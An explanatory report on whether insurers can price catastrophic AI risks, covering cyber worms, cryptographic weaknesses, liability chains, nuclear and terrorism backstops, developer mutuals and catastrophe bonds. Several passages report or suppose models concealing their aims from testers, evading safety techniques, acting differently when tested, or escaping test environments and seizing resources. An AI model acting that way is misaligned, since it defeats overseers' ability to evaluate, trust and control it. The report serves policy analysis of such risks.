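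SaferAI's model adds up the damage from many separate attacks, so it shows how average claims might change but does not directly address accumulation. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is more relevant because it examines malware that spreads by itself and destroys data, as NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI identified the hardest step in creating such a worm, then asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records what would happen if AI made that step widely achievable. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

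A tripling could greatly increase the capital an insurer needs. Suppose the insurer had put the chance of such an attack at 0.3% a year. That is rarer than once in 200 years, so the attack would not on its own determine how much capital the insurer had to hold. If the estimate rose to 0.9%, the attack would determine that amount, and the insurer might need hundreds of millions of dollars more, even though its average claims had barely changed.

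The GovAI estimates assume that the capability becomes widely available, so an insurer would also have to judge how likely that is. GovAI stresses that its sample was small and its evidence fragmentary. The figures also cover damage to the whole economy, so an insurer would have to work out how many of its customers a worm would reach and how much of their loss its policies would pay for after limits and exclusions for acts of war. Even so, this is the kind of estimate that cyber insurers could most use, because it links a capability that developers can test for to the probability of one very large loss.

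### Weaknesses in cryptography

Another shared risk became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers. Both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

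Almost every business with a cyber policy depends on encryption, often on the same few algorithms. If criminals could break one of them, an insurer's losses might look more like the last column of the table at the start of this section than the first. Underwriters cannot examine the finding, and they don't know which algorithms are affected, how much computing power an attack would need, or how soon someone else might find the same weakness. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in current use. That is good evidence that the problem is real, but it isn't enough for an insurer to calculate a premium.

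Secrecy is easy to justify here because publishing the details could cause the losses that insurers fear. Underwriters can still act on what they know. A one-year policy sold in December 2026 will run until December 2027, months after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch from the older algorithms. Before selling it, an insurer could ask whether the applicant knows where it uses those algorithms and when it will replace them. The insurer could also add up the limits on its policies for customers that have no plan to replace them.

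## Can an insurer use a finding that a model has catastrophic capabilities?

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography could cause the kind of losses that cyber insurers already pay for. Developers also test for dangers that have never led to an insurance claim, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape human control. Nobody can reliably price either danger. An insurer can still sell a small, fixed amount of cover against them, and test results can help it decide whether to do so and on what terms.

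### Six criteria for an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, who studied the limits of insurance, published eight criteria for judging whether private companies can insure a risk. Leung and colleagues compress them into six. A risk is easiest to insure if:

- losses happen by chance
- the insurer can estimate how likely they are and how much they will cost
- losses are independent of one another, so that pooling works
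- the largest possible loss has a ceiling
- some premium is acceptable to both the customer and the insurer
- policyholders don't cause losses on purpose, or become much more careless once they have cover.

Suppose one developer's tests show that its new model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. Suppose also that another developer finds its model hiding its aims from testers, which could be a sign that it will escape control.

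An attack with the virus would be deliberate, but for the developer it would be an accident, just as a burglary is for a shopkeeper. Harm from an escaped model is harder to classify. The developer would not want it to happen, but liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If tests had shown the model working against its developer, the insurer could argue that the developer should have expected worse. The insurer could make a similar argument about the virus if the developer had known that its safeguards were weak and released the model anyway. A test that reveals a danger can therefore make it harder for the developer to claim for the resulting loss.

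Both risks clearly fail the criterion on estimates, because there are no past claims to count and informed people disagree enormously. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* reports that rivals and White House officials think Anthropic overstates the worst cases and uses its warnings to slow competitors. Even an insurer that believed Amodei's figure could do very little with it, because the figure isn't for any particular year and human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim.

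Tests for loss of control may be getting less informative. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned as a result. An underwriter can usually hope that next year's test will be better than this year's, but tests for loss of control could get worse.

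Neither loss would be independent of the insurer's other losses. A man-made epidemic would produce claims on life, health, travel and event policies in the same months, and would probably reduce the value of the investments the insurer holds to pay them.

A policy limit makes the criterion about a ceiling easier to meet, because it caps what the insurer pays even though the harm from an epidemic has no practical maximum. Berliner treated limits as a separate criterion, while Leung and colleagues consider them under maximum loss.

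Trout and colleagues take a similar view of what ordinary insurers can do, even though AIUC would gain from a larger market. They think insuring against weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control will require institutions built for the purpose.

### From "the model can" to "the insurer pays"

Even a certain finding of capability is several steps away from a claim. For a developer's liability policy and a biological weapon, five things have to happen:

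| Step | What evaluations contribute |
|---|---|
| Somebody tries to use the model in an attack | Almost nothing. Records of banned accounts and police investigations are better evidence |
| The safeguards fail | Red teaming can estimate how often, at least against the attacks the testers thought of |
| Mass harm follows | Capability evaluations show how useful the model's help is, but not whether the attacker can get materials or avoid arrest |
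| A court holds the developer liable | Nothing directly, though the developer's response to the results may be evidence of negligence |
| The policy covers the claim | Nothing. This depends on the wording |

Loss of control can happen without anyone attempting an attack. The model has to act against its developer's wishes in ordinary use, and the developer's monitoring has to miss this or fail to stop it. Evaluations can provide evidence about both steps, so in principle they cover more of the steps to loss of control than of the steps to a weapons attack. But this evidence is useful only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere, and a developer that has caught the model hiding its aims will doubt that it does.

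An insurer would also have to guess how a court would treat a mass attack. A developer could argue that the attacker's crime, and not the model, caused the deaths. Courts do sometimes hold a technology company partly responsible when others were also involved. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury found Tesla partially responsible for a fatal crash involving its autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. However, a mass attack is quite different from a car crash.

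Some invented numbers show how these doubts combine. Suppose that 15 people a year make a serious attempt to use the model for a biological attack, and that the safeguards fail for one in 10 of them. One in 1,000 of those failures ends in a catastrophe. A court holds the developer liable for one in five catastrophes, and the policy covers one in three of those. Multiplying the five numbers gives a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the insurer has to pay, while the chance of a catastrophe is 15 times as high.

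Suppose each number could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√5, or 12. The chance of paying could then be anywhere from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 117,000.

Better evaluations would narrow this range only partly. Even if perfect tests removed all doubt about the safeguards and whether harm would follow, three uncertain steps would remain. The combined factor would fall only to 3^√3, or about 7, and the range would still run from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 67,000. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that the number of would-be bioterrorists can be estimated to within a factor of three, which would be very hard.

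The insurer has the most control over the last step, whether the policy covers the loss, because it writes the policy. If the wording is clear about weapons, the chance of coverage is close to zero or one, and the insurer has one fewer probability to estimate.

### A $500 million policy for a $100 billion catastrophe

Suppose an insurer sells a developer a policy with a limit of $500 million, and that a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of harm for which the developer is liable. The pure premium is the insurer's expected payment, before it adds anything for expenses, profit or capital:

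| Annual chance that the policy pays | Pure premium | Share of the harm the policy pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | 0.5% |

If the catastrophe caused $1 trillion of harm, every premium in the table would stay the same, and the policy would pay for 0.05% of the harm. The insurer needs to know whether the loss would exceed $500 million, but how far it exceeds that doesn't affect the price. This lets an insurer cover part of a loss that has no upper bound. The probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knows, does affect the price, and changes the pure premium by a factor of 100 between the first row and the last.

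An insurer may be able to tolerate this uncertainty. If it charges $5 million a year, the premium covers the expected payment as long as the true chance is below 1 in 100. The underwriter then doesn't have to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and only has to be confident that the chance is below that threshold. This is a much easier question, and a test result could help answer it.

The premium also has to cover the cost of capital. A cautious insurer might want the full $500 million available at all times. If its investors expect a 10% return on that money, the insurer needs another $50 million a year, which is 100 times the pure premium in the first row. The total would be $50.5 million at a chance of 1 in 1,000 and $50.005 million at 1 in 100,000, so the probability would hardly affect the premium. In practice, a large insurer can often use the same capital to back several unrelated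 risks, since a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake are unlikely to happen in the same year. It would be less able to do this for an AI catastrophe that also hit its other policies and investments.

The developer's more ordinary liabilities would also affect the price. A general policy with a $500 million limit would pay as much for a lost copyright case as for an epidemic. If ordinary claims have a 1 in 50 chance each year of using up the whole limit, they add $10 million to the pure premium. Even the highest catastrophe figure in the table would add only 5% to that, so passing or failing a weapons test could make almost no difference to what the developer pays.

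A policy like this would protect $500 million of the developer's own money but make very little difference to the victims, so it would be misleading to call the catastrophe "insured".

### Findings that change a decision

An underwriter who can't price a finding still has to decide what to do about it. If the tests show that the safeguards are easy to get around, the insurer can require the developer to fix them and have them retested before cover begins. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards held up well, a low limit for weapons claims may be enough. A model that hides its aims is a harder case, because a clean result after retraining might only mean that the model had become better at hiding them. It would be more sensible for the insurer to exclude loss of control, or decline to insure the developer, than to set a condition that nobody can check.

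The insurer can also tie the policy to the developer's own release rules, so that breaking them voids the cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if its evaluations or monitoring show that a model needs more testing. It also warns investors that such decisions could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. These risks give a developer a reason to release a model too early. The policy condition would give it a reason to wait, though losing $500 million of cover may not count for much against the profits from a new model.

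Conditions like these work only if someone checks that they are met. CSIS points out that cyber insurance matured without the verification underwriters needed to make policyholders reduce their risk, rather than only price it. For catastrophic risks, verification may have to come before pricing, because an insurer can check whether a safeguard is switched on long before it can estimate the probability of an attack.

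Findings can also help an insurer plan for losses outside its AI business. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how insurers in the US government's terrorism insurance programme estimate their total losses under given scenarios, such as a cyberattack that takes down several cloud platforms or a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. The article proposes a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Nobody would have to estimate a probability, and capability findings could help in choosing scenarios that are at least technically possible.

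A life insurer might learn more from this exercise than an AI insurer would. Suppose it has two million customers with an average of $100,000 of cover. If an epidemic killed one in every 1,000 of them, it would owe $200 million. It would usually have to pay whether the virus came from a laboratory or a bat, and no court would have to decide whether an AI developer was to blame. The last two steps of the chain would not apply, so a finding about biological weapons is in some ways more relevant to life insurance than to the developer's liability policy. If the insurer considered the potential loss too large, it could hold more capital or buy more reinsurance.

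### The case against, and the nuclear example

One objection is that insurers have struggled with much easier risks. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers could not model cyber risk at first because they lacked good data on how often losses occurred and how much they cost. Organisations did not have to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. A reporting law could reveal those incidents because they were already happening, but the problem is worse for AI catastrophes that haven't occurred, since there is nothing to report.

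Competition could also push prices too low when a risk is uncertain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that sceptics of insurers as private regulators point to cases where insurers underpriced risk to win market share. (Trout works for AIUC, but the company did not fund this article.) If reasonable estimates of the annual risk of a catastrophe run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the most optimistic insurer can win the customer by offering the lowest price. Experience would be very slow to correct that price. Even if the true annual risk were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 98% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years, and the low price would appear justified throughout that time.

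Another problem is that one model's failure could lead to many claims at once. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could not afford to pay if an AI provider's mistake became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". This is a strong argument against selling catastrophe cover to thousands of businesses that use the same model. It is a weaker argument against selling the developer one policy with a fixed limit, although the insurer would still have losses on its other policies at the same time.

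People who are more hopeful about AI insurance often cite nuclear power, and Trout includes it with cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism as case studies of insurers pricing catastrophic risks. When American insurers began to cover commercial reactors in 1957, the reactors had almost no operating record. A study for the US Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Experts consulted for the study put the chance of a major release of radiation at anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. Their estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, a much wider range than in the example above.

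The insurers offered cover anyway, through pools in which many companies shared each policy. The pools offered up to $60 million of liability cover per site, which was a huge amount for the time but less than 1% of the worst-case damage. Insurers relied on engineers to inspect the plants, and came to vary premiums according to what the engineers found. They therefore sold capped cover for a catastrophe of unknown probability, based on technical evidence and without a history of claims.

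It is harder to show that nuclear insurers charged the right price. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) by the time of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. One serious accident in 500 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval for the accident rate of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which is at the edge of that interval, so the accident did not disprove the estimate, although many people thought it had. An insurer who had assumed 1 in 200 and one who had assumed 1 in 10,000 could each have claimed to be right, even though the first would have expected 50 times as many accidents.

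Three Mile Island released little radiation, so it was not the kind of loss that had worried liability insurers most. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the plant cost more, around $1 billion, of which the owner's property insurers paid their full limit of $300 million. No American reactor has had the kind of accident described in the 1957 study, so the price of insuring against one has never really been tested.

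The insurers also seem to have known that their prices were partly guesswork. Under a plan that began in 1957, they put part of each premium into a reserve and refunded it after ten years if losses had been low. This let them charge a cautious price without keeping the extra money if they had overestimated the risk. An AI insurer could do the same, but AI changes so quickly that the developer might be running an entirely different kind of system by the time it got its refund.

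The nuclear example shows that insurers can sell some cover without claims data, but it is weak evidence that they can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Engineering inspection probably helps more with some AI findings than with others. It suits a nuclear reactor because the basic design stays the same for decades, engineers understood many of the ways it could fail, and a faulty valve behaves the same whether or not someone is inspecting it. Testing safeguards against biological misuse is somewhat similar, since a red team can send the same kinds of request that an attacker would, see which ones get through, and test again after a repair. Inspection is much less suited to loss of control if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave differently during the test. So it seems reasonable for insurers to put more weight on tests of safeguards against weapons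 than on a clean result for loss of control.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

AI developers are known to have bought only small amounts of cover compared with the losses they might cause. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), summarising the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the true amount was much lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* gives the figure as about $300 million, but it draws on the same Financial Times report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Semafor calls Aon the insurer, but Aon is a broker, which arranges cover, so other companies would have to pay the claims.

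Even the higher figure is only 0.3% of $100 billion. The sources all agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might owe from lawsuits it already faced, which concerned copyright and a teenager's suicide, not weapons. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which would mean setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. That can be a sensible way to prepare for a lawsuit, but OpenAI would bear the whole loss itself.

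Anthropic's filing is more recent and describes catastrophic risks much more directly. Its risk factors begin on page 26 and, by Nolan's count, take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes, it also says that its most capable models could give useful help to people seeking dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail to stop them.

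Anthropic says its current insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm that AI incidents could cause, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Anthropic adds that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warns that insurers may lack the expertise. More investors could increase capacity, but their money would not help an underwriter estimate whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

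Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a filing like this, partly because shareholders could sue them over one they left out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. The warnings are better evidence about Anthropic's insurance, because the company knows what cover it has bought and has little reason to tell investors that the cover is inadequate if it isn't.

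Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a loss much smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others for certain losses without limit. An insurer limits every policy so that it can survive being wrong about the probability of a loss, but Anthropic has no such protection for these promises.

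Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion, so a $500 million policy would add only about 0.4% to what victims could try to collect. In principle, the company could pay for a $100 billion catastrophe from its cash. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and it would find it very hard to raise more money just after causing a catastrophe. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay the damages it owes. Anthropic would be judgment-proof at $1 trillion of harm even if it still had all its cash. Trout lists being judgment-proof as one of the main reasons a company may take too little care, because any harm beyond what it can pay costs it nothing.

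## Who could pay for an AI catastrophe, and what testing would they demand?

No AI developer could pay for $1 trillion of harm, and neither could its insurers. Most proposals therefore divide the loss into layers, with a different payer for each. Many borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents.

### Nuclear and terrorism insurance

Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. According to Trout and colleagues, the nuclear industry then pays collectively, up to about $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Operators pay their shares of the $13 billion only after a large accident, at about $137 million for each of the country's 95 reactors.

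The Act caps liability at the total of the private and industry layers. If damages exceed that cap, Congress promises only to take whatever action it finds necessary, so any further compensation for victims would depend on a future vote.

Terrorism insurance divides losses differently. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Lenders required the cover, so major building projects stopped and some aircraft could not fly. In 2002, Congress created a programme that makes insurers offer terrorism cover and shares their losses. After a large attack, an insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant policies, and the government then pays 80% of the remainder. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government $800 million. If total insured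 losses stay below a threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

Nuclear operators must pay for one another's accidents before taxpayers do, while insurers get the government's terrorism backstop without paying for it in advance. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Price-Anderson, the nuclear programme, has instead earned the government a modest profit. This profit is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no accident has come close to reaching the government's layer of coverage.

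Both programmes could be too small to cover an AI catastrophe. Payments under the terrorism programme stop at $100 billion a year, but Carpenter and colleagues report that one modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Congress chose the $100 billion cap and could set a different one for AI.

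Trout and colleagues favour a government backstop for AI partly because the government could demand something in return, such as compliance with security requirements, more transparency or contributions to the backstop's costs. The government has much less bargaining power if it waits until after a disaster to decide whether to help.

### A mutual owned by the developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by AIUC's Trout, Kvist and Dattani, proposes that an industry layer for AI be run by a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. America's oldest mutual is a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by the same three people.

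The frontier developers would pay into the mutual and, as its owners, bear its losses. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout and colleagues expect traditional insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money.

The nuclear industry has two organisations that do this kind of work. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, sends teams that include engineers from other operators to inspect and grade each plant. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Reddy writes in a newsletter on AI liability that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that somebody else's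 negligence could cost them money under Price-Anderson.

NEIL is an incomplete model for AI because it doesn't cover harm to the public. In nuclear power, a separate pool of ordinary insurers covers that harm. A frontier mutual would have to cover liability to the public itself, and that liability is much harder to estimate than the cost of repairing a plant.

Peer review would require more evidence than the scores in a system card. If a model escaped from a restricted test environment, reviewers from other developers would want its logs, its earlier test results and a record of what its developer did about any warnings. They could then test their own models for the same weakness. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts rarely produce this kind of investigation, because most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft.

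Lawfare has also published a rival proposal for a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The organisation could also make binding rules, but its members would not necessarily share the cost of one another's accidents.

The main objection to the mutual is that it would have very few members, and they compete intensely. If one of five developers went bankrupt after a catastrophe, the other four would each have to pay $3.25 billion to raise $13 billion, probably just as investors were pulling out of AI companies. Incident reviews could also reveal to rivals how a developer trains its models.

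Supporters reply that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer's reputation, and that sharing losses would give developers another reason to watch one another. This explains why developers might accept inspections, but it doesn't explain how so few companies could spread a huge loss. AIUC also has a commercial interest in a mutual, which would need the kinds of standards and audits AIUC sells.

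### Compulsory insurance

Developers have little reason to insure against a loss that would bankrupt them, because much of the benefit would go to the victims. Trout therefore argues for a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks and encouraging them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. With only one insurer, nobody could win customers by underestimating the risk.

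The law would not let a developer rely on a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only its owner. If a developer paid premiums to its own captive, the money would stay within the group, and no outsider would share the loss. The captive would also have little reason to question the developer's test results.

Weil wants compulsory insurance too, but for losses that private insurers can pay. The government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent, while insurers would judge which models are safe. They would base premiums on the computing power used in training, capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys its models. They would also charge more when a system was hard to evaluate. Policies would last a year, but the insurer would reassess the developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run, a public release of a model's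 weights (the numbers that make it work), or test results showing unexpected capabilities.

Trout and Weil disagree about where compulsory insurance would do the most good. Trout thinks customers and ordinary liability already give companies fairly strong reasons to prevent small product failures, so a broad requirement with low coverage limits would achieve little. Weil responds to worries about extreme risks by arguing that many precautions, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring what agents do, prevent both small and large losses.

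That argument is persuasive for cyberattacks and models that escape their test environments, but less so for biological weapons. A developer with poor safeguards against biological weapons might face no small claims before a catastrophe, so an insurer that covered only small losses would have little reason to test those safeguards.

Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer facing such a loss would go bankrupt, as the developer would. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight.

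*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. Developers would have to meet safety criteria to be eligible, and regulators could change those criteria as the technology developed. The paper presents this as an alternative to brittle rules and licensing. But if insurance is compulsory and only eligible developers can get it, the criteria are effectively a licence, and someone in government would have to decide which evaluations satisfy them.

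Stetler's industry pool also serves a different purpose from the one in Price-Anderson, where operators pay only after a very large accident. If the AI pool covers recurring losses, the government's layer would have to begin at a much lower level of damage, and taxpayers would carry more of the risk. Taxpayers already carry this kind of risk in one of Stetler's precedents, the federal flood insurance programme, which has had to borrow tens of billions of dollars from the Treasury because its premiums did not cover its claims.

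### Pools modelled on shipping clubs

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) uses the example of shipping instead. British shipowners formed the first protection and indemnity club in 1855, when insurers did not want to cover shipowners' growing liabilities to crews, passengers and other ships. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the clubs share the cost above that. They jointly buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion, and have agreed to share larger losses, up to about $9 billion.

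Afroze would create similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. The three would share the next $450 million and buy reinsurance for anything above that. Large users, such as organisations that make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year with AI, would have to join, so careful companies could not opt out and leave only careless ones in the pool. Victims could claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a member that had broken its rules.

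The pools would mostly need performance evidence, not tests of dangerous capabilities. A member could lower its contributions with regular bias audits, human oversight, outside audits and continuous monitoring.

Sharing works well in shipping because ships in different oceans rarely sink for the same reason. But a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all use the same AI model. Suppose a fault in it causes a $400 million claim in each of the three pools. Each pool pays the first $50 million and passes $350 million to the shared layer, which must then cover $1.05 billion. Each pool owes a third of that, or $350 million, which is the same amount it passed on. Reinsurance would not help either, because no single claim reaches $500 million. The pools could still be useful for ordinary AI failures, but they would work poorly in a catastrophe that hits every sector at once.

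### Catastrophe bonds

Investors outside the insurance industry could also put up some of the money. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The money would flow in three steps:

1. Investors buy bonds from a company set up for the purpose, which keeps their money in safe assets.
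2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium.
3. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the investors' money pays for the damage. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top, for a total coupon of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is no more than the private layer of Price-Anderson, but Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

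A "Catastrophic Risk Index" would set part of each developer's coupon, so safer developers would pay less. The index would use evaluations of dangerous capabilities and alignment from organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would also have to accept outside audits and publish risk data. As with the proposed score for AI agents, there would be no record of losses to use in deciding how much weight to give each test.

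The bond also needs a precise trigger. Paying out only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payout might not match the harm. Reti and Weil suggest that the money could go into escrow after a measurable event and stay there until a court confirms liability. An insurer or investor would still have to check that the developer's monitoring could detect the event.

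Some supporters hope that bond prices would show how likely a catastrophe is. Reti and Weil argue that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they couldn't understand them, or because a catastrophe would also reduce the value of their technology shares. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about the risk than investors do, so somebody would still have to do an expensive assessment.

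Even if a bond sells, its price doesn't give a clear probability. Investors in past catastrophe bonds have typically wanted a coupon of three to six times the expected loss, so a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss anywhere from 2% to 4% a year. For very rare events, the price would be of almost no use for estimating the probability. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of wiping out the investors' money, even a coupon of seven times the expected loss is only 0.07%, and few investors would read the documents for so small a return.

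Comparing developers' bonds could be more informative. If one developer's coupon rose after a bad evaluation but its rivals' did not, investors would probably be reacting to something specific to that developer.

With a catastrophe bond, the investors' money is at least certain to be available when a payout is due. That certainty is expensive, which helps explain why these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

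### Liability rules decide what there is to insure

A liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so a change in the law can change the insurer's risk even if the technology stays the same. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Its insurer has to predict both whether an accident will happen and how a court will judge the developer's tests and safeguards.

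Strict liability would make the developer pay for certain harms however careful it had been. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the insurer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying each year, partly because a court would hold the developer liable for only one catastrophe in five. If a law made the developer liable every time, the chance would rise to 1 in 2,000. But the insurer would have to estimate four uncertain numbers instead of five, so the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of about 12 to a factor of 9. The cover would cost more, but the insurer would learn more about its price from evaluations.

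The law could also make liability exclusive, so that victims could sue only one company for a given kind of harm. Many countries place liability for nuclear accidents solely on the power station's operator. For AI, this rule could prevent one accident from leading to claims against the developer, the cloud provider and the business that used the model. Trout finds that no-fault or exclusive liability would work best with compulsory insurance.

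Under a proposal in Lawfare for shared residual liability, frontier developers would be jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible company could not pay. If a developer caused $100 billion of harm and could pay only $60 billion, four others might owe $10 billion each. This seems unfair to careful developers, but it would give them a reason to monitor their rivals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that it might also lead developers to form mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

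Weil's best-known idea is to award punitive damages after a near miss, so that a developer pays for the catastrophe it almost caused. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm but victims could collect only $100 billion. Charging $9 billion for each near miss would make up the missing $900 billion on average. A developer might be able to pay these smaller amounts, even though nobody could pay for the full loss at once.

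But the court would need to know how close the near miss came to a catastrophe, and underwriters can't estimate much the same number. If the true ratio were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the right charge would be $900 million. Many American states also restrict insurance for punitive damages, so the developer might have to pay them itself. That could improve deterrence, but it wouldn't create much of an insurance market. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether this would benefit society.

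### Scores from classified tests

Governments can run tests that private evaluators cannot, because some of the necessary knowledge about weapons is secret. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government providing a backstop could give insurers summary scores from these tests, for example on how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They think insurers would use the scores directly to set prices.

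That seems too optimistic. A summary score would still be a capability finding, so it would help an insurer more in deciding whether to offer cover, and on what terms, than in setting a price. The insurer also couldn't check how the testers reached the score. The most helpful score would probably report how often a developer's safeguards failed, on a scale consistent across companies and years.

Classified test results would be hard to keep secret. If an insurer doubled a developer's premium the week after a test, outsiders could guess the result. A mutual insurer would have an extra problem, because its owners would be the tested developer's competitors. It would need staff with security clearances who could use the scores without showing them to the owners.

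### The law in December 2026

No federal bill appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance. The closest is probably the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 with bipartisan support. According to Weil, it would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. He says an amendment could connect those audits to compulsory insurance.

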